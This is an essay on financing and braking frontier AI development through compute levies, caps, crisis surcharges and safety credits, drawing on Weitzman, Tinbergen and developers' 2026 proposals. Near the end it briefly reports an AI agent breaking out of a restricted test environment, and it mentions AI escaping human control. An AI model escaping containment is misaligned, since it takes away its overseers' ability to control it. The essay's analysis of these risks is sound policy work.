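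In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes collecting a tax before deciding exactly how to spend it. He argues that nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs or when. His suggested 10 percent surcharge roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes, and the law would reserve the money for displaced workers. This lets the government choose the form of support later, but if AI's main harm turned out to be something other than unemployment, the government would have to change the law to spend the money on it. A large unspent balance would also tempt any legislature that was short of money, and the legislature could pass another law to spend it on something else.

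### Can spending reduce more risk than the price does?

Ergas notes that a corrective tax can raise far more money than the net benefit of the change in behaviour it causes. For example, a 20 percent levy on $100 billion of compute spending, set equal to the harm from that spending, would raise $18 billion if the elasticity of demand were 0.5. The reduction in compute would produce a net gain of only about $0.9 billion, so the government would cancel out that gain by wasting 5 percent of the revenue. Spending the revenue well could matter much more than the levy's effect on compute use.

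The next table shows how effective the spending would have to be to reduce risk as much as the higher price of compute does. It uses the same base and elasticity and assumes that risk falls in proportion to compute. That assumption probably overstates how much the higher price reduces risk, because a levy can also discourage safety research.

| Levy | Revenue | Share of the risk the price removes | Share each $1 billion of spending must remove to match it |
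|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 20% | $18 billion | 8.7% | 0.48% |
| 100% | $71 billion | 29% | 0.41% |

The last column barely changes, but the first $100 million of spending should do much more good than the last $100 million. Governments have few evaluators, and a small budget could pay for the most important tests. With a 0.1 percent levy, the spending would have to remove only one part in 2,000 of the risk to match the effect of the price, so it is very likely to do more.

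At higher rates, the supply of scientists may limit safety work more than money does. At the British AI Security Institute's cost per technical employee, $18 billion a year would pay for about 20,000 technical staff, roughly 200 times as many as the institute has. Ergas warns that when scientists are scarce, extra research money mainly raises their pay or draws them from other useful work. A government could spend more on chips for safety research, but that would restore some of the demand for compute that the levy had removed.

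Developers' reactions can also undo some of the benefit. In Gan's racing model, they race faster when safety research becomes more productive.

Charles Jones estimates how much to spend on reducing the risk of AI catastrophe by starting with the value people place on survival. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country gave up about 4 percent of its annual output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

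This reasoning supports large budgets, but not a strong earmark. Even the 100 percent levy in the table would raise less than a quarter of the $310 billion a year that Jones's model implies, so an agency that could spend only the levy would have far too little. If the risk is so low that the best budget in the model is zero, the earmark would keep paying for work that was not worth its cost. The right budget depends on the size of the risk and how much of it money can remove, while an earmark ties the budget to how much compute companies buy.

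### An agency, a UN fund or national treasuries?

Money from an international levy could pay for an inspectorate like the IAEA, help poorer countries use AI, or stay with the governments that collect it. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) develops the second option. It describes a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help countries with almost no AI capacity acquire basic computing, data, skills and a national strategy.

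This fund would not inspect frontier developers, so it would reduce catastrophic risk only indirectly. The UN argues that technical knowledge would let more countries take a meaningful part in writing international rules. Sharing benefits could also win support for inspections. The IAEA, for example, carries out inspections and also helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power, which gives countries without nuclear weapons something in return for admitting inspectors.

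The UN suggests that large technology companies volunteer 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions, rather than pay a tax. Raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower rate. The UN's report cites the air-ticket levy for Unitaid as a model, but that levy has raised an average of about $130 million a year, and at that pace reaching $1 billion would take almost eight years. Companies could also stop giving at any time.

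The UN report also suggests selling bonds that donor governments repay over many years, as the vaccine alliance Gavi has done. This makes money available sooner without tying it to AI's growth. If a compute levy repaid the bonds instead, investors would want compute use to keep rising.

The UN wants its fund to be able to close once it has met its goals. That suits a programme for building data centres and training staff, but not an inspectorate, whose work continues for as long as companies develop dangerous systems. The fund could also make grants depend on results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. A safety agency would find it harder to show results, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that inspections worked. Paying it for each inspection would encourage it to do many easy ones.

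National treasuries can move money to its most valuable use, but each may ignore the benefits of safety to other countries. Suppose a $500 million inspectorate prevented $5 billion of expected harm, spread evenly across the world's population. Americans are about 4 percent of that population, so they would gain only $200 million, and a US government that counted only benefits to its own citizens would refuse to fund the inspectorate by itself.

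This argument weakens as the estimated risk rises. If the chance of extinction were 1 percent, removing a thousandth of that risk would be worth $34 billion to Americans alone, at Jones's value of a life. A government that believed the risk was this high would pay for inspections even if nobody else did. Disagreement about the risk may therefore be a greater obstacle to funding an agency than unwillingness to pay for other countries' safety.

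National treasuries could afford an agency without a levy. If the United States and China split an IAEA-sized budget of $508 million equally, each would owe $254 million a year. Either government could withhold its share during a dispute, and a nationally collected levy would not prevent that, because the same government would collect it. An agency could protect itself better by holding a year's budget in reserve, which would give it time to find other contributors.

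## Is it better to use one levy, or a small fee and a separate brake?

An inspectorate the size of the IAEA needs about $500 million a year, while delaying frontier training by several months would take a levy of around 100 percent. That levy would raise $71 billion on $100 billion of compute spending, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. A government can't get both the delay and a budget of only $500 million from one levy, because the rate that produces the delay also determines the revenue.

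In the 1950s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen formulated a general rule for this kind of problem. A government with several independent targets needs at least as many instruments, meaning things it can set directly, such as a tax rate or a legal limit. The rule comes from simple algebra, where two equations with only one unknown usually have no solution.

One levy can still serve both purposes in some cases. If the regulator's budget is a minimum and not an exact target, the 100 percent levy covers it and leaves about $70 billion for the treasury. One rate can also serve both purposes if the risk is so low that the corrective rate is about the same as an oversight charge. An apportioned fee combined with a charge per operation may also be a single tax in law, but Tinbergen would count it as two instruments because the government can adjust the two parts separately.

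Two levies with different names can also amount to one tax. A 0.1 percent safety fee and a 25 percent slowdown tax on the same spending add up to a 25.1 percent tax.

A fee and a brake affect each other even when they are separate. If a cap cut compute use by 30 percent, a 0.1 percent fee would have to rise to about 0.14 percent to raise the same amount. The government should therefore choose the brake first, then set the fee to cover the budget from the remaining compute.

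### When is a limit better than a price?

The brake could be a high tax or a compute cap. If the government knew exactly how developers would respond, it could get the same result from either. In practice it would have to guess. To halve compute use, it would need a tax rate of 41 percent if the elasticity of demand is 2 and 300 percent if it is 0.5. A cap would halve use in both cases, but the government wouldn't know in advance how much that would cost developers.

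In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which of these mistakes does more damage. Applied to compute, his result depends on three quantities:

- *h* is how much the harm from the last unit rises when developers use one more unit.
- *c* is how much the value of the last unit to developers falls when they use one more.
- σ² is the variance of that value, which measures how wrong the government's estimate is likely to be.

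Then

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (*c* − *h*) ÷ (2 × *c*²).

A tax is better when *c* is larger than *h*, because holding developers to a fixed amount quickly becomes expensive. A cap is better when *h* is larger, because even a small excess does a lot of harm.

Suppose the government expects the best amount of compute to be 100 units, where the last unit earns developers $50 million more than it costs them and does $50 million of harm to others. The government can cap compute at 100 units or tax it at $50 million a unit. Compute then turns out to be worth $20 million more per unit to developers than the government expected. If developers gain $1 million less from each additional unit than from the one before (*c* is $1 million), they use 120 units under the tax and 100 under the cap.

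| Rise in harm with each extra unit (*h*) | Best amount | Loss under the cap | Loss under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 million | 116 units | $160 million | $10 million |
| $4 million | 104 units | $40 million | $640 million |

Gradual social harms, such as job losses that grow as AI spreads, probably look more like the first row, while a sudden catastrophe looks more like the second. The blogger felipecalerof makes a similar division, with caps for loss of control and catastrophic misuse, and taxes for unemployment and other harms that build up smoothly.

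The case for a cap is weaker when nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. Suppose a $10 billion disaster will happen once compute passes a threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200 units. Each unit then adds half a percentage point to the chance of disaster, or $50 million of expected harm. Because this amount is the same for every unit, *h* is zero and the $50 million tax is exactly right. If researchers could narrow the range to between 100 and 110 units, the expected harm from each additional unit would jump from zero to $1 billion at 100 units, and a cap at that level would be much safer than a tax.

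Another part of Weitzman's analysis supports a cap even without a known threshold. Uncertainty about harm doesn't by itself favour a tax or a cap, but the balance shifts towards a cap if harm and profit rise together. Suppose the discovery that makes compute worth $20 million more per unit also makes each unit do $20 million more harm. The best amount is then still 100 units. Even in the gradual case, the cap is exactly right, while the tax lets use rise to 120 units and loses $250 million. AI that speeds up AI research could have this effect by making research compute both more profitable and more dangerous.

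Taxes work better when many independent producers share the cuts, because those who can cut most cheaply will cut most. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they use similar methods, so this advantage is smaller. Trading allowances under a cap could recover some of it, but *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. As felipecalerof points out, an operation in a frontier laboratory can be more dangerous than one in a start-up. If the leading developer could pay the most for allowances, trading would move compute to where it is most dangerous.

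### A cap with a tax underneath

The brake that felipecalerof proposes for catastrophic risk has four parts:

- A cap limits the R&D compute that each company can use in a year.
- A progressive tax applies just below the cap, with a rate that rises as the company gets closer to it. Small companies pay nothing.
- A separate cap limits the compute in any single training run.
- A company can earn a higher R&D cap by submitting a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that it can manage the risks of moving faster. The regulator has to approve it.

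The proposal leaves the levels open. For illustration, suppose a unit of compute costs $100 million and the cap is 100 units a year. The first 50 units are untaxed, the next 20 are taxed at 20 percent, the 20 after that at 100 percent and the last 10 at 300 percent.

| R&D compute used | Rate on the last unit | Tax owed | Tax as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 0% | Nothing | 0% |
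| 60 units | 20% | $200 million | 3% |
| 80 units | 100% | $1.4 billion | 18% |
| 100 units | 300% | $5.4 billion | 54% |

Five developers using 80 units each would pay $7 billion a year, almost 14 times the IAEA's regular budget. The cap itself raises no money. As compute becomes more useful, developers will use more of it despite the higher rates, so the tax will restrain them less over time, but the cap will still stop them at 100 units.

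The limit on single runs stops a developer from putting its whole allowance under the yearly cap into one training run. Final training runs use only about a tenth of R&D compute, so such a run could be ten times the usual size. At 5-fold growth a year, training runs normally take about 17 months to grow tenfold. A very large run is also harder to disguise as customer service than thousands of small experiments are.

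The higher cap could be a strong incentive for safety research. Suppose each extra unit would earn a developer at the cap up to $500 million and cost it $400 million, including tax. Permission to use 20 more units would then be worth up to $2 billion. But the developer would also have a reason to present weak evidence as strong, and the regulator would need experts who could tell the difference.

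Felipecalerof doubts that compute can always be classified cleanly. A company might use a model to produce training data or to do its accounts. The suggested test is whether the company controls the compute and the output helps its R&D. Inspectors would count all the operations involved, including those in failed runs, rather than spending or chip-hours, which are easier to manipulate.

Companies could also split up to avoid the cap. In the example, a developer using 100 units would owe $5.4 billion, but two companies using 50 units each would owe nothing, and each could double its compute before reaching its cap. The law would therefore have to add together the compute of related companies, and it might still miss a group of formally independent companies that shared their results.

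Even without evasion, published research and ideas that leak between companies would keep the field advancing, so felipecalerof suggests that a limit on the whole field might be necessary too. A cap on each company also holds back only the leaders, so followers could catch up. In most of the racing models, a closer race with more serious rivals is more dangerous.

To address mass unemployment, felipecalerof proposes a separate tax on AI services that rises with the model's capability. A flat token tax, such as the one Irwin and colleagues propose, would charge tools that help workers at the same rate as tools that replace them. The rising tax makes sense only if more capable models replace more workers, so felipecalerof would introduce it only if employment data showed that pattern. Competition from open-weight models limits the rate. If a task costs a company $1 with an open-weight model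 on its own machines, and a developer charges 80 cents for the same task, the company will switch to the open-weight model if the tax exceeds 25 percent.

### Progress that builds up behind a limit

An overhang is progress that builds up while a limit is in force and takes effect when the limit ends. During a pause on large training runs, for example, chips still get cheaper and researchers still find better algorithms.

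Suppose training compute would otherwise grow 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 10-fold, for a combined 50-fold gain. Suppose also that safety research is most useful during a critical window that spans a 10-fold gain, which would normally take seven months. If a six-month pause ended just before this window, developers could make a 7-fold gain almost at once. They would cross most of the window in one jump and the rest in about a month. The pause would add six months before the window but shorten the window itself by about the same amount.

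This is the extreme case. Felipecalerof expects developers to make up only part of the lost progress, and the effect fades if the pause ends long before the window begins. A brake that lasts through the window works much better. If it halved the logarithmic growth rate, crossing the window would take 14 months.

The overhang grows faster under a fixed cap than under a constant levy. With an elasticity of 1, repealing a 100 percent levy would let developers double their compute, however long the levy had lasted. If a cap had frozen training compute for two years, repealing it would let them increase that compute 25-fold to make up for the growth they had missed.

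A growing overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce. Suppose a forbidden level of capability costs $1 billion to reach when the limit starts. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year and chips 1.49-fold, reaching that level would cost $67 million after one year and $4.5 million after two. Many more companies and governments could then afford to break the limit, and each would gain a larger lead by doing so.

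For these reasons felipecalerof prefers gradually rising limits to fixed ones. A government could also keep a limit until progress slowed naturally, or add restrictions on chip production and published research, but those restrictions would be very costly.

### Other ways to combine a fee with a brake

Four other designs would divide the work of raising money and changing behaviour differently.

| Design | Revenue | Behaviour |
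|---|---|---|
| Low rate with a crisis surcharge | Small and steady, with a large sum in a crisis | Little change until the surcharge begins, then a sharp cut |
| Charge refunded by output | Almost nothing left for the regulator | Moves compute towards whatever earns the refund |
| Credit for safety spending | Costs the government money | More safety research, or more research with that label |
| Low levy now, brake later | Enough for oversight | Little change until the legislature adds the brake |

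**A crisis surcharge.** Paul Bernd Spahn's version of the Tobin tax charges a very low rate on ordinary currency trades and adds a heavy surcharge only when an exchange rate moves outside a band around its recent average. A compute levy could charge 0.1 percent in normal times and add 200 percent when an index of AI capability rose faster than a set pace. On $100 billion of annual spending, with a demand elasticity of 1, the low rate would raise about $100 million a year. Three months of the surcharge would raise about $17 billion and cut compute use by two thirds while it lasted. The surcharge revenue should go to the treasury so that the regulator doesn't profit from declaring a crisis.

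The main difficulty is finding a reliable trigger for the surcharge. Exchange rates are public and change by the second, but a capability index depends on tests, and a developer could avoid the surcharge by keeping its best model secret. Developers would also postpone training runs until the surcharge ended, creating an overhang.

For job losses, the trigger is easier to measure. Choi and Connell propose a national sales tax on AI use, with a rate that an independent body would tie to unemployment caused by AI, according to TaxProf Blog (2026). The rate could fall below zero, which would make the tax a subsidy. It is the only policy they compare that improves welfare in both of the futures they model. They therefore argue that people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down should both accept it in advance.

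In 1992 Sweden began charging large boilers 40 kronor for each kilogram of nitrogen oxides they emitted. The government returns almost all the money to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce. If two plants produce equal amounts of energy and one emits 30 tonnes while the other emits 10, the first pays 1.2 million kronor, the second pays 400,000 and each gets 800,000 back. The dirtier plant therefore ends up 400,000 kronor worse off, and the cleaner one gains that amount. Because the industry as a whole loses very little, Sweden could set a high rate without much opposition, and emissions per unit of energy roughly halved over the next fifteen years.

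A levy could charge developers for R&D compute and return the money in proportion to sales. Suppose two developers have equal sales, but one spends $12 billion on R&D compute and the other spends $4 billion. With a 50 percent charge, they pay $6 billion and $2 billion, and each gets $4 billion back. The first has a reason to move chips from research to serving customers.

But the refund weakens the incentive when there are few payers. Each extra dollar of R&D costs the first developer 50 cents in tax, but 25 cents of that is refunded. With five equal sellers, the net charge is 40 cents, so the government would need a rate of 62.5 percent to bring the net charge to 50 cents. A Swedish plant produces too small a share of the energy for its refund to weaken the incentive much. Refunding by sales also rewards wider use of AI, which adds to any danger from models already in service. An overseer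 would still need separate funding.

**Safety credits.** Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. They would cut taxes for companies that do safety research and give customers an incentive to buy secure products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. They argue this would make safety profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so it wouldn't put American companies at a disadvantage to China.

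A 25 percent credit on $1 billion of safety research would cost the government $250 million, about half of an IAEA-sized budget. An ordinary income tax credit is worth little to a developer that makes a loss, but the government could let companies deduct the credit from a compute levy instead. Any credit gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research. A credit also doesn't slow development, and in Gan's racing model developers respond to better safety research by racing faster. Taking back tax benefits after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it.

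A legislature could pass a small levy now and build the registers, meters and audits that a later brake would need. Felipecalerof sees a case for starting with a weak slowdown and strengthening it if the evidence justifies doing so, because that would be easier to accept politically. The opposing argument is that a government able to impose a slowdown might do so when another tool would work better.

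A low fee gives the government the records but not the power to slow anyone down. For those records to support an R&D cap later, the first levy has to count operations, divided between research and customer use, even though accounts of total spending would be enough to collect 0.1 percent. Developers have much less reason to falsify those counts when the charge is small, so early records would also give inspectors a baseline for detecting later evasion.

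### What did developers ask for in late 2026?

The developers who called for a slowdown in late 2026 asked for rules rather than taxes. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic was then competing with OpenAI for the lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for legislation, none of which is a tax: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and controls on the pace of frontier development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the testing rules would include the power to block both releases and internal training. The controls on pace would stop developers from training or deploying more capable models without matching gains in safety and security.

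The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

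If each day of waiting delayed frontier training by a day, a 14-day wait would cause the same delay as a levy of about 6 percent, assuming an elasticity of 1 and 5-fold yearly growth in training compute. A wait of 60 to 90 days would match a levy of 30 to 49 percent. The wait also repeats with each new frontier model, whereas a constant levy causes a single delay. Six waits of 90 days would total 540 days, equivalent to a levy of nearly 1,000 percent. These comparisons overstate the effect of waiting, because people and older models can continue capability research during the wait.

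Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a similar calculation to show how little the 14-day version would achieve. If AI escaped human control after six more generations of models, the waits would delay that by only 84 days. Häggström thinks developers should stop altogether, without waiting for their rivals. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

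In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, call for limits on AI capability itself to keep people in control as superintelligence approaches. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, identifies two principles in their plan: the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer must show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each one. Neither principle involves a tax. The plan doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

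OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower.

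A limit of this kind would catch capability gains from better algorithms, which a compute levy misses. It could still miss gains from letting a model think longer or use tools, because those don't change how well the model predicts text. Inspectors also can't test a model until it is at least partly trained, while a compute cap can prevent the run from starting.

Voluntary limits raise the problem of who chooses them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company could propose limits that it expected to meet anyway. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily halted work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment. OpenAI says the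 pause came "at a real competitive cost" and wants shared rules so that careful developers don't fall behind.

Both plans would need expert staff to run tests and judge safeguards. A 0.1 percent charge on $100 billion of compute spending would cover the $88 million a year estimated earlier for 100 evaluators, without changing any of the rules.

### Does a low fee become a licence to continue?

A low fee might do harm by making dangerous development seem acceptable. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently begun to see lateness as a service they could buy. A frontier developer could similarly argue that paying for its own supervision meets its obligations, and legislators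 might decide that they had dealt with the problem.

The American charge on chips for China shows how a payment can replace a ban, but paying a regulator doesn't have to give a company the right to keep operating. American nuclear plants pay fees that cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, and the commission can still order a reactor to shut down. Banks also pay for supervisors who can restrict their business. In both industries, companies pay because they are supervised, and they must also meet the safety rules.

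The objection is much stronger if a legislature passes the fee alone and promises the brake for later, because developers could then point to the fee as a reason to do nothing more. To prevent this, the law that creates the fee could also set a start date for the compute cap and give the regulator power to stop a training run. Developers who wanted to avoid the cap would then have to persuade the legislature to repeal it, not just to do nothing.
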